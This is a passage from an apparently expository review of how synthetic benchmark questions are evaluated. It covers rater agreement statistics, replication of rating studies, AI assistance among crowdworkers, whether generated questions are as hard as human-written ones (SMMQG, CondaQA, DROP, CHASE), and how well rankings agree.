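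Fluency ratings can be even less consistent. If alpha roughly equals the correlation, QGEval's first-round alpha of 0.23 implies that a study would need about 11 raters per question to reach 0.75. This matters mostly to researchers who want to identify which individual questions are badly written. SMMQG's average of 4.53 covers 300 items, so random disagreement largely cancels out, and its 0.85-point lead over MMQA is far too large to be due to chance.

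### Why high agreement can mean little

When two people rate the same items, the simplest measure is how often they agree, but two raters who approve nearly everything will agree nearly always. If each of them accepted 92.7% of answers at random, they would still agree on 86% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, which also handles more than two raters and missing ratings.

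For *Linguistic Appropriateness and Pedagogic Usefulness of Reading Comprehension Questions* (2020), Horbach, Aldabe and colleagues had two experts and two crowdworkers rate each of 299 English biology questions, 235 of them generated by software. The 14 experts were colleagues with some background in language technology and teaching, and the 211 crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Raters judged a question on later criteria only if it passed the earlier ones. For each criterion, the table covers the questions that both raters in a pair rated on it.

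| Criterion | Experts: agreement | Experts: kappa | Crowdworkers: agreement | Crowdworkers: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 80% | 0.56 | 73% | 0.31 |
| Clear what it asks for | 65% | 0.21 | 64% | −0.01 |
| Students could probably answer it | 91% | 0.53 | 71% | 0.10 |
| Rater would use it in class | 47% | 0.03 | 57% | 0.01 |

Horbach and colleagues concluded that crowdsourcing, as they had set it up, was not a reasonable way to evaluate such questions. Crowdworkers agreed with each other barely more often than chance would predict on everything except whether a question was understandable. On clarity, the crowdworkers' raw agreement was almost the same as the experts', and the difference appears only in kappa.

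This is a reason for caution about SMMQG, but it doesn't directly refute it. SMMQG's workers all had degrees, and they judged whether a short source supports an answer, which is more concrete than guessing what students could manage. Raters should agree more when checking an answer against a passage than when judging clarity, but SMMQG's design left no way to confirm this. Even the experts agreed poorly on classroom usefulness, so using experts doesn't guarantee agreement on subjective questions.

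Kappa becomes less informative as questions get better. Horbach and colleagues also had experts rate 152 questions that teachers had written in Basque. The experts agreed on whether a question was understandable 95% of the time, yet kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was −0.02. Nearly all the questions were understandable, so chance agreement was also about 95%. The same effect probably partly explains the poor alphas in the BenchBench audit. A study of a pipeline that writes mostly good questions should therefore also report the raw counts, especially how many of the items that one rater rejected were also rejected by the other.

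Researchers can mix in deliberately faulty items to get a useful kappa. Wu and colleagues could have used the three test items on each worker's form this way. If all 25 workers had seen the same three, their ratings would have shown how far people agreed on those items, but the paper reports only how many each worker got right.

### Repeating a rating study

The strongest check on a set of human ratings is to collect them again from other people. Braun (2025), in *ReproHum #0031-01*, did this for a 2022 study by Yao and colleagues, whose system wrote questions and answers about children's stories. In the original study, five people rated 722 question-answer pairs from 1 to 5, with two raters for each pair. The pairs came from Yao's system, an older system called PAQ, and human authors. Braun recruited five specialists in language processing and repeated only the readability ratings, which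 correspond roughly to SMMQG's fluency ratings. Florescu and colleagues had already repeated the study in 2024 with undergraduates.

| Who wrote the pairs | Yao and colleagues, 2022 | Florescu and colleagues, 2024 | Braun, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.95 | 4.71 | 4.38 |
| New system | 4.71 | 4.52 | 3.85 |
| PAQ | 4.08 | 4.17 | 3.14 |

All three studies ranked the writers in the same order, and Braun confirmed every readability claim in the original, but the scores changed a lot. The new system scored 0.86 points lower in Braun's study than in 2022, a larger difference than the 0.63 points between it and PAQ in the original. In Braun's study, the human-written pairs scored lower than the new system had in 2022.

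An average fluency of 4.53 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another score from the same raters. A company that rated its own questions at 4.2 couldn't conclude that they were worse than SMMQG's. The gap between two systems is only slightly more stable. The new system led PAQ by 0.63 points in the original, 0.35 in the first repetition and 0.71 in Braun's. With only three writers to rank, the same order would appear by chance one time in six, and human writers would be expected to rank first anyway.

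Agreement was also worse than the original study suggested. Yao and colleagues reported alphas between 0.73 and 0.79, but Braun's raters reached only 0.41, and Florescu and colleagues got 0.43 when they recalculated alpha from the original data. So the original raters had probably agreed no better than Braun's, and the published figures were wrong or came from a calculation that nobody has been able to repeat. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging two raters with an alpha near 0.41 gives a reliability of only about 0.58.

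Braun suggests that the lower scores may come from the vague definition of readability, the different mix of raters, or higher expectations of machine-written text in 2024, after the release of ChatGPT. Braun's study can't separate these explanations. The original paper lacked details that Braun needed to repeat the work. Yao and colleagues supplied their rating spreadsheet and described their raters but could no longer find the instructions, so Braun had to write new ones.

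### What researchers usually report

Papers in this field commonly omit details about their human ratings. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 things that a paper with human ratings ought to report, such as the instructions, the raters' pay and how the researchers handled disagreements. Five people then read 284 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025 that used human ratings to evaluate long machine-written texts. They counted an item as reported if the paper gave any information about it.

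| What the paper reports | Share of the 284 papers |
|---|---|
| The qualities that people rated | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | about half |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How researchers resolved disagreements | about 30% |
| Raters' pay | 29% |
| Statistical results | 9% |
| A power analysis to choose the sample size | none |

The typical paper reported 7 of the 20 details. SMMQG is unusually thorough by this standard. It reports at least ten, including the full instructions, screenshots of the form, pay, recruitment criteria and significance tests. These details let readers find its weaknesses, such as the single rater per item and the test-item results.

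Mei and colleagues also found that studies tended to use similar numbers of items and raters without giving reasons. The median study had 170 items, and the most common number of raters was three, followed by two. A score of 90% on 170 items has a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 94%, so a study of that size can distinguish a good system from a poor one but not from a slightly better one. None of the papers used a power analysis, so their sample sizes reflect custom, budget or convenience more than the difference the researchers hoped to find.

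Mei and colleagues also found little quality control in the papers they read. Only 6% of the papers filtered out careless responses, and 22% described any procedure for ensuring good ratings. SMMQG did both to some degree, with its attention checks, bonuses and review. Mei and colleagues' figures are somewhat uncertain, because deciding whether a paper reports something takes judgment. On the yes-or-no questions, the less experienced readers matched the lead researchers' answers 81% of the time (kappa 0.51), but this was measured on only five papers.

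### When raters lean on a model

Researchers use human raters to get a judgment that doesn't come from a model. A rater can lose that independence by seeing the model's answer first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers labelled texts, and some of them saw a language model's suggested labels. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the model's labels. Models scored much higher against those labels than against labels from unassisted people.

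Those were subjective tasks, where a suggestion can easily sway people. SMMQG's raters had sources to check against, so the effect was probably smaller, but they still saw GPT-4-Turbo's answer and judged whether it was correct. In a stricter design, raters would answer the question themselves before seeing the reference answer, as the experts did in Islam and colleagues' study. That takes more time per item, so the same budget would cover fewer items.

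Crowdworkers can also use a chatbot to do the task. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly than earlier work, which relied on workers' own reports or on unreliable detection software. They matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. All 408 workers used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68% had used it for at least one submission. But ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of submissions, and this share did not increase over the three years.

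That is reassuring for SMMQG, whose raters came from Prolific in this period. If 1% of its ratings involved ChatGPT, about four items would be affected. But 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so a small study is at risk from a single heavy user. One such worker among SMMQG's 25 would have rated 17 items, or 4% of its items. Assistance was also more common in longer and better-paid tasks, and a 90-minute task is long. The 1% could be too low, because three-quarters of the donors also used other AI services whose histories the researchers didn't see.

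Workers had little financial reason to avoid using AI, since researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions clearly banned it. Half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's optional detector doesn't screen because it covers only open-ended text. SMMQG's form collected only ratings, so the detector wouldn't have covered it.

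The choice of platform matters far more than these details. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in summer 2025 and looked for signs of AI in the written answers, mainly copying and pasting. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could be from 3% to 19%, but the difference between the platforms is far too large to be luck. A rating study on Mechanical Turk would now risk collecting ratings that come mostly from chatbots.

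AI agents that complete studies alone are a separate concern. Sehgal and colleagues, in a study that Prolific's own researchers took part in, estimate that these agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detection tool. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used a different set of detection tests on seven platforms and found that the results varied widely.

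Telling workers not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked not to use it, but they flagged only four in the ordinary group, so the difference could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk worked less well. At least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question.

Ratings give researchers little evidence of whether a rater used AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written responses, usually because of the writing style or a suspiciously short completion time. Yes-or-no ratings can't be checked for writing style, and time is a poor clue, since the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer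 than the others, if anything. Test items don't solve the problem either, because a strong model may well rate them correctly and earn the bonus. Researchers can instead require a short written reason for some ratings, as Kim, Kang and colleagues did for every rating below a pass on the KLEAR questions. They can then look for copied or oddly similar text. A reason that doesn't match the source is also a sign of a careless rater.

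## Whether generated questions are as hard as human-written ones

The difficulty of a test's questions affects how clearly it separates models. Suppose two models each answer 95% of easy questions correctly, but one answers 60% of hard questions correctly and the other 40%. If nine-tenths of the questions are easy, the models score 91.5% and 89.5%. If half are easy, they score 77.5% and 67.5%, a difference that is much easier to detect.

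Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, work out the theory behind this. They estimated how hard the questions in 25 popular benchmarks are, using item response theory, a method from exam research. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(b − θ))

A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question that matches its ability and a 73% chance on one that is a unit easier. In ten of the benchmarks, the questions were spread so unevenly that evening them out would require moving each one by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. Some stretches of the scale can also have no questions, so a model that improves only there gets the same score as before.

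To compare the difficulty of generated and human-written questions, researchers have to give both kinds to the same models. The most thorough attempt is *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025), in which GPT-4-Turbo recreated parts of two crowdsourced reading tests based on Wikipedia passages, CondaQA and DROP. CondaQA questions are about what follows from a negated statement, and DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic.

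### How contrast sets work

Both tests include contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical items with different right answers. In one CondaQA passage, slightly reworded here, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car. The question is whether he could use his guitar after the fire, and the answer is yes. In the edited passage, the fire also destroys the guitar, leaving only the car, so the answer becomes no. A model that guesses from the words "guitar" and "except" will get one of the two wrong.

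Consistency is the share of CondaQA's question groups in which a model answers correctly for every version of the passage. A full group pairs one question with four passages: the original, one that rewords the negation, one that changes what the negation applies to, and one that removes it. This is a harsh measure, because a model with an independent 80% chance on each passage would get all four right only 41% of the time.

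Edited DROP questions often have an added step. One original question asks how much more a Jean-Michel Basquiat painting sold for in 2007 than another did in 2008. The edited version asks how much more one sold for in 2016 than the other two combined.

### Getting GPT-4-Turbo to follow the guidelines

Gill and colleagues started by giving GPT-4-Turbo the instructions the crowdworkers had received. One of the researchers then checked 16 questions for each promising prompt and counted a question as valid if it met the test's original guidelines. A CondaQA question, for example, has to be about the negated statement and ask for something the passage only implies.

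Given the crowdworkers' instructions, the model wrote 3 valid CondaQA questions out of 16, or 4 when the prompt asked for the question alone. A new prompt that led the model through the meaning of the negation raised the number to 6. The biggest improvement came from having the model write eight questions for each passage and keep the first that passed a series of checks, each made by a separate model call. When the checks included one for questions that merely restate the negation, 13 of 16 were valid.

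On DROP, the crowdworkers' instructions at first produced 10 valid questions out of 16, while the researchers' first prompt produced only 4. Filtering helped here too, and adding examples of nine kinds of numerical reasoning raised the count from 7 to 12. On CondaQA, however, adding examples of reasoning types cut the count from 13 back to 6, so a change that helps on one benchmark may hurt on another.

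The final DROP prompt produced 16 valid questions out of 16, but in a larger sample of just over 100, 88.7% were valid. At that rate, the first result could have been luck, especially since the team had picked the best of several prompts. For CondaQA, 72.8% of 114 questions were valid. Across the types of edits the model made, the valid share ranged from 98.2% for removing a negation to 65.0% for adding a step to a DROP question.

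### What 16 researchers preferred

The team asked 16 language-processing researchers and doctoral students to imagine they were building the tests. Each saw pairs of questions or edits, one human-written and one generated, in random order, and chose the one that better fitted the specification.

The results were close. The generated CondaQA questions won 11 comparisons, lost 10 and tied 10, and the generated DROP questions won 8, lost 6 and tied 18. Generated edits that reworded a negation won 10 and lost 6, but generated edits that added a step to a DROP question won 6 and lost 11.

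Gill and colleagues conclude that people generally preferred the generated versions, partly because the lead grows when they count only generated items that both the rater and one of the researchers considered valid. On CondaQA questions, the lead becomes 8 to 3. This comparison is unfair because it removes the bad generated items but keeps the bad human-written ones. The full counts suggest that researchers considered the two versions about equally good.

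Raters accepted only 58% of the human-written CondaQA questions as valid, compared with 65% of the generated ones. Gill and colleagues think the generated questions follow the guidelines more literally, while crowdworkers interpret the guidelines in their own ways and add flourishes.

### Scores on both versions

To get reliable answers to the generated questions, the team recruited 59 workers on Prolific, collected three answers to each question and kept the questions on which at least two workers agreed. The 1,242 answers cost $1,744, or about $4 per question, which was more than it cost to write the questions.

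Five models then answered the questions in both versions. Each cell of the table gives the score on the original, then the score on the generated version. The DROP question scores measure how much a reply's words overlap with those of the right answer, and numbers must match exactly.

| Model | CondaQA questions | CondaQA, all four passages right | DROP questions | DROP, question and edit both right |
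|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 / 79.7 | 39.5 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 81.8 | 28.0 / 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 / 84.1 | 37.2 / 47.7 | 61.7 / 84.8 | 34.0 / 60.0 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 / 83.1 | 41.9 / 52.3 | 74.3 / 90.9 | 60.0 / 76.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 / 81.4 | 51.2 / 36.4 | 50.5 / 74.6 | 28.0 / 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 / 76.3 | 39.5 / 38.6 | 57.9 / 75.8 | 22.0 / 44.0 |

Every model scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated version of DROP than on the human-written original. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the generated questions, but Llama, from a different company, gained slightly more than GPT-4-Turbo did, so a model's familiarity with its own questions can't explain the gap.

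The gap between generated and human-written DROP questions is probably exaggerated because the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it but 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, which is close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. The other two models with scores on a larger set of human-written questions show the same pattern.

| Model | Larger set of original DROP questions | Original sample in the comparison | Generated questions |
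|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 84.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70.9 | 50.5 | 74.6 |

The generated questions are only 2 to 7 points easier than the larger set. The small sample has the advantage of coming from the same passages as the generated questions, but it contains only questions to which people later added a reasoning step, and those may have been harder from the start. Gill and colleagues investigated another explanation, that the sample has more numerical answers than DROP as a whole, and rejected it because the generated questions have even more.

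On CondaQA the gap is smaller and less consistent. Llama, as an exception, did worse on the generated questions, getting all four passages right for 36.4% of them and 51.2% of the human-written ones. That difference nearly disappeared when the team asked about each passage in a separate chat instead of all four in one conversation, with Llama scoring 27.9% on the human-written questions and 27.3% on the generated ones.

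The order of the models on CondaQA also changed. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy on the original questions and the highest on the generated ones, while Llama fell from first to third. Gill and colleagues take this as a sign that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones even for comparing models. However, each version had at most about 60 questions, so a few answers could reorder the models. With separate chats, the five models' scores were within two questions of one another on the generated version, compared with ten on the original, so their order on the generated version means little.

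### SMMQG against MMQA

Wu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for SMMQG. They took 300 SMMQG questions, half extraction and half multi-hop, and 300 MMQA questions of the two matching types. They then tested the eight systems from the main evaluation in the same way.

| System | MMQA | SMMQG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B + LLaVA-7B | 55.0 | 68.0 | +13.0 |
| Vicuna-13B + LLaVA-13B | 61.0 | 75.0 | +14.0 |
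| Qwen-Chat + Qwen-VL-Chat | 65.7 | 78.5 | +12.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73.9 | 75.9 | +2.0 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 80.7 | 89.6 | +8.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 87.3 | 86.9 | −0.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 93.0 | 92.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 96.4 | 97.4 | +1.0 |

The generated questions were much easier for the three open systems and about equally hard for the Claude models. The strongest systems had little room to improve, but Claude 3 Haiku had more room and still gained only 2 points from a score of 73.9. The gap between the weakest and strongest systems was 41 points on MMQA and 29 on SMMQG, so someone who tested only on SMMQG would have underestimated how far behind the open models were.

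Finding the right sources was about equally hard on the two benchmarks. The E5-Large retriever found 54.3% of them in its first five results on MMQA and 53.5% on SMMQG, even though it had been used to build SMMQG.

Faulty questions could have made MMQA harder, since raters had found its questions clumsier and less often answerable. Wu and colleagues replaced every question that was unanswerable or had a fluency rating below 4 with new ones they had checked by hand, then tested the systems again. MMQA was still harder, so bad phrasing is an unlikely cause. But the replacement rule didn't cover wrong reference answers, which raters had found in 20% of MMQA items, including some with fluent, answerable questions.

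### Why generated questions might be easier

Wu and colleagues suspect that a model picks the most obvious question to ask about a source, while crowdworkers try to be original. Some of the question pairs that Gill and colleagues published fit this explanation. One passage describes a faint star that lies more than a degree from the south celestial pole and is barely visible on a clear night. The crowdworker asked whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it to steer to within one degree on a cloudless night. The reader has to notice that the star is both faint and more than a degree from the pole, and the cloudless night is a distraction. GPT-4-Turbo asked whether navigators could rely on the star under cloudy skies or near city lights, which can be answered with common sense.

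A DROP passage about an American football game shows the same thing. The human question asks how many more yards the last touchdown covered than the first. The generated question asks how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored, and the passage describes his last one as his second of the game.

The human-written CondaQA questions are also longer, averaging 27 words compared with 18 for the generated ones. Extra length can add conditions that a reader must keep track of, as in the question about the sailors, or it can just be wordiness.

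Filtering probably also makes generated questions easier. Wu and colleagues say that SMMQG drops many questions that its question-writing model can't answer. Gill and colleagues wonder whether their prompts, which split the writing into small steps with a check after each, made the questions more valid but easier. They also kept only the generated questions on which workers agreed, but did not filter the human-written questions this way for the comparison.

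Filters can't fully explain the difference in difficulty, though. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) used one simple generation method without a filter and still found a consistent gap between human-written and generated tests, which suggested that the generated ones understate difficulty. Two of its four datasets had no more than 100 human-written questions each.

DROP and MMQA were also written to be hard for models. DROP's crowdworkers could submit only questions that BiDAF, a reading model of the time, got wrong, and MMQA's earned a bonus for rewording questions so that a baseline model failed. Gill and colleagues deliberately didn't generate questions this way, so part of the difference in difficulty comes from the DROP and MMQA writers' efforts to defeat a model. Gill and colleagues describe no such rule for CondaQA, where the gap was smaller.

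Some of the difficulty of the human-written questions may also come from flaws in them. A crowdworker asked how many yards the quarterback Philip Rivers completed in another game, but the passage lists only his touchdown passes, so a model could lose marks for a sensible answer. This is probably a minor factor, because people scored 96.4 on DROP and 91.9 on CondaQA.

Generated questions can be as hard as human-written ones when nobody has tried to write questions that defeat a model. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) compared generated and human-written multiple-choice reading questions for Portuguese elementary pupils and found them similar in difficulty and in how well they separated strong pupils from weak ones. The prompt mattered here too, since questions were easier and weaker when the model wrote the question first and the answer options later.

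### Asking a model for harder questions

Wu and colleagues suggest adding a request for difficulty to the description of each question style, but models don't reliably judge how hard a question is. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026), a model wrote 378 questions for data science courses and labelled them easy, medium or hard. The labels mostly tracked text length and the type of task, from recall to analysis, that the model had assigned at the same time. For about 70% of the questions used in lectures, every student answered correctly.

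Different questions may also be hard for people and for models. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), people's scores on French trivia fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. On topics outside the models' knowledge, the models scored close to random guessing even on beginner questions.

Newer pipelines define difficulty through features that software or another model can check. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation* (Hwang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on features such as vocabulary, sentence length and the amount of reasoning. One model drafts a passage and its answer options, checkers list every broken limit, and other models revise the draft to fix them. Across eight levels of difficulty, 92.29% of the items met every limit.

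To choose those levels, the team had a model compare the difficulty of pairs of questions. They kept two neighbouring levels only if the model put them in the right order often enough. Human experts later made similar comparisons, and a model rated the questions' validity. These comparisons measure how hard a question looks, since nobody took the test. The method also rewrites the passage, so it can't be used on documents whose wording must stay the same.

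In *DICE* (2026), a model writes harder versions of maths problems by adding a reasoning step. Three other models then rate whether the answer is right and whether the new problem is harder. The researchers also counted more steps and arithmetic operations in the new problems. Extra steps probably do make a problem harder, but these counts don't measure how well anyone did on the problems.

Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025), in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*, measured difficulty directly, by testing models. Their pipeline, CHASE, writes the answer first and then hides it:

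1. GPT-4o invents a person with a question, such as a student in New York who wants to know how to refuse a rent increase.
2. It writes an answer with several points and assigns them to different documents.
3. It writes similar questions whose answers will serve as distractions, such as how to raise the rent on a sublet flat.
4. It writes long documents that contain both the real points and the distractions.
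5. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checks that the real points are all there and that no distraction helps to answer the question.

The team then discarded half of the problems that GPT-4o-mini had solved twice. They compared the remaining problems with 100 questions that GPT-4o wrote when simply asked for more like these, with the same share of solved problems removed.

| Model | CHASE questions | Directly prompted questions |
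|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.2% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.1% | 73% |

A pipeline can therefore produce questions that its own question-writing model often gets wrong, and asking for them directly works poorly. However, an answer failed if it left out one point or included anything irrelevant, so a model that gives long answers may have lost many marks. Patel and colleagues also concede that nobody checked every item, that some are probably ambiguous or wrong, and that some of the wording is unnatural or hard to follow.

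### Difficulty that comes from mistakes

Good models appear to fail questions with wrong reference answers, so any pipeline that keeps the questions models fail will collect faulty ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated questions have wrong reference answers, and a strong model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly. If the team keeps only the questions the model appears to fail, 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain, which raises the error rate from 5% to 34%. With a weaker model that answers 60% of the sound questions correctly, the error rate would be about 12%. The error rate after selection therefore rises as models improve, and checking a sample before selection won't reveal it.

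Some generated questions may seem hard because they are faulty. Patel and colleagues prompted a model directly for complex maths problems and discarded most of those that GPT-4o-mini could solve. Of the 100 problems they examined, 34 had an error or an unclear statement. The KLEAR questions that people rated were all ones that GPT-5 nano had failed, and the raters found faults in about a sixth of them.

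In BenchBench, Zheng and colleagues asked models to write a set share of adversarial questions, which were meant to exploit typical mistakes but still have one clear answer. Their filter removed 18.5% of these, compared with 8.1% of the ordinary questions. Among Qwen3-Next's Chinese questions about other people's beliefs, strong models scored 62 points lower on the adversarial ones than on the ordinary ones. The researchers attribute this to effective question design, but so large a drop could also mean that some wrong reference answers got through the filter.

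Their results also show that hard questions can be good or bad. The table compares the easiest and hardest question sets for two subjects.

| Subject | Question-writing model | Average score of the answering models | Broken items removed | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, with images | GPT-5 mini | 88.7% | 2.1% | 0.235 |
| Medicine, with images | Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 76.6% | 19.6% | 0.105 |
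| Computer science, in Chinese | GPT-5 mini | 86.5% | 1.7% | 0.391 |
| Computer science, in Chinese | Qwen3-Next 80B | 80.3% | 5.0% | 0.434 |

Doubao's medical questions were the hardest, but nearly a fifth were broken and the rest separated the models poorly. Qwen's computer science questions were also the hardest in their group, but they separated the models best. A low average score alone therefore doesn't show whether questions are sound or separate models well.

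Software can check many maths answers, which helps separate hard questions from broken ones. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a model earns a reward for problems that another model fails to solve, but only if a verifier accepts the problem and its solution. Without the verifier, the easiest way to earn the reward would be to write a broken problem. Symbolic software makes this check almost perfectly reliable. The team wanted the problems for training rather than testing, and three rounds of training on them raised a model's scores on three sets of integration problems by 22 to 24.5 points. Software can seldom derive the answers to questions about a company's documents, so a model or a person has to check them.

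Gill and colleagues doubt that selecting for difficulty is worth the effort. It would mean generating questions, checking them, collecting at least three human answers for each, testing models on them, and repeating until the questions were hard enough. They also object that this makes the test adversarial. Researchers had already questioned whether tests built to defeat a model still resemble natural language, and a question kept because its odd wording led a model to a wrong answer is weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary requests. DROP and MMQA are open to the same objection, since their crowdworkers also had to write questions that a model got wrong. For now, Gill and colleagues recommend generated questions for large sets of simple checks, and human writers for unusual cases and complex passages.

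## Whether generated tests rank systems as human-written tests do

A company choosing between systems mainly needs to know which is better, and a test that is too easy can still rank them correctly. In the simplest form of item response theory, making every question easier by the same amount raises all the expected scores and leaves their order unchanged. The table gives the expected scores of three models on two tests, one a unit easier than the other.

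| Model | Ability | Harder test | Easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| B | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| C | 2 | 88% | 95% |

The gaps between models are narrower on the easier test, so chance can reverse the models' order more often. With 100 questions, the harder test would wrongly put B ahead of C about one time in 400, and the easier test about one time in 40. An easier test can rank models just as reliably, but it needs more questions.

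The argument fails if the generated questions are easier for some models than for others. To check this, researchers give the same systems both generated and human-written tests and compare the rankings.

### Two reversed pairs out of 28

Wu and colleagues compared eight systems' scores on SMMQG and MMQA. They reasoned that if MMQA is a useful test and SMMQG ranks systems the same way, SMMQG is useful too.

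| System | Rank on MMQA | Rank on SMMQG |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen-Chat + Qwen-VL-Chat | 6 | 5 |
| Vicuna-13B + LLaVA-13B | 7 | 7 |
| Vicuna-7B + LLaVA-7B | 8 | 8 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of systems and checks whether both tests put the same one ahead:

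tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 on average when they are unrelated. Eight systems form 28 pairs, and the two tests order two of them differently, Sonnet against Gemini and Haiku against Qwen. Tau is therefore (26 − 2) / 28 = 0.86. Wu and colleagues count anything above 0.8 as strong agreement. They conclude that SMMQG can replace MMQA for choosing models, at least for the two question styles that the tests share.

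The agreement between SMMQG and MMQA looks better than it should because the systems were so different. They scored from 55 to 96 on MMQA, and almost any sensible test would separate the top of that range from the bottom. SMMQG gave the same order as MMQA for all 20 of the 28 pairs whose MMQA scores were more than 10 points apart. It reversed two of the eight closer pairs, which gives a tau of 0.5 for those eight. The closer pairs are a better guide to how SMMQG would do as a replacement, since people rarely hesitate between two systems that are 30 points apart, but eight pairs are very few.

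The overall figure also narrowly met the threshold. On SMMQG, Haiku beat the larger Vicuna and LLaVA combination by 0.9 points, the equivalent of fewer than three questions out of 300. If their order had been reversed, tau would have dropped to 0.79.

In both reversals, a Claude model lost its lead. The pattern is clearer after converting each score p to the ability scale of item response theory, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, an evenly easier test would raise every system by the same amount. From MMQA to SMMQG, the three open systems and Gemini rose by 0.55 to 0.72 units and GPT-4-Turbo rose by 0.34, while the three Claude models barely moved (−0.04 to 0.11). The paper doesn't discuss this pattern. Some of it may be chance, but uneven shifts like this can change rankings.

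GPT-4-Turbo graded the replies to both tests, so any bias toward a certain style of answer would have made the two rankings agree more. The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of test. On the full SMMQG test, ranking the systems by how much their answers' wording overlaps with the reference answers, instead of by GPT-4-Turbo's grades, reverses the order of four of the 28 pairs of systems. Ranking them by BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, reverses eight.

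For retrievers, Wu and colleagues report a tau of 0.87, but it is based on only six scores from each test. They scored the three retrievers on their first five results and again on their first ten. Treating the six scores as six systems gives 15 pairs, and only one pair changes order between the tests. With five results, BM25 trails OpenCLIP on MMQA but leads it on SMMQG.

Three of the 15 pairs compare a retriever's first five results with its first ten. The order within these pairs is fixed in advance, because the first ten results always contain at least as many right sources as the first five. This leaves 90 possible orders of the six systems instead of 720. Five of the 90 match the MMQA ranking at least as well as SMMQG's does, so agreement this good would occur by chance about one time in 18 (0.06). The published p-value of 0.02 was calculated without this constraint. E5-Large won clearly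 on both tests, and the other two retrievers were too close to rank.

### Four retriever settings and five answering models

The number of systems limits what any ranking comparison can show.

| Systems | Pairs | Chance that two unrelated rankings match exactly | Tau if one pair is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 17% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 4% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.8% | 0.80 |
| 8 | 28 | under 0.01% | 0.93 |
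| 24 | 276 | under 0.01% | 0.99 |

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* ranked only four or five systems at a time. It used four document collections. Two, SQuAD and ASQA, were public sets of questions about Wikipedia. The other two came from the software company Pega and contained questions people had asked its internal assistants, with answers corrected by experts. Each collection had 94 to 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote 100 more for each.

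In one experiment, GPT-4o mini answered every question under four retriever settings, which passed it one passage, up to five, up to ten, or ten regardless of how poorly they matched the question. The settings mostly ranked in a similar order on the generated and human-written questions, but the agreement depended on the scoring measure. Averaged over the four collections, tau was 0.84 with BLEU, which counts short word sequences shared with the reference answer, and 0.67 with both ROUGE, another overlap measure, and a measure of similarity in meaning.

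With four settings, a tau of 0.67 means that one pair out of six was reversed in each collection. The order was also easy to get right, since more text generally led to better answers.

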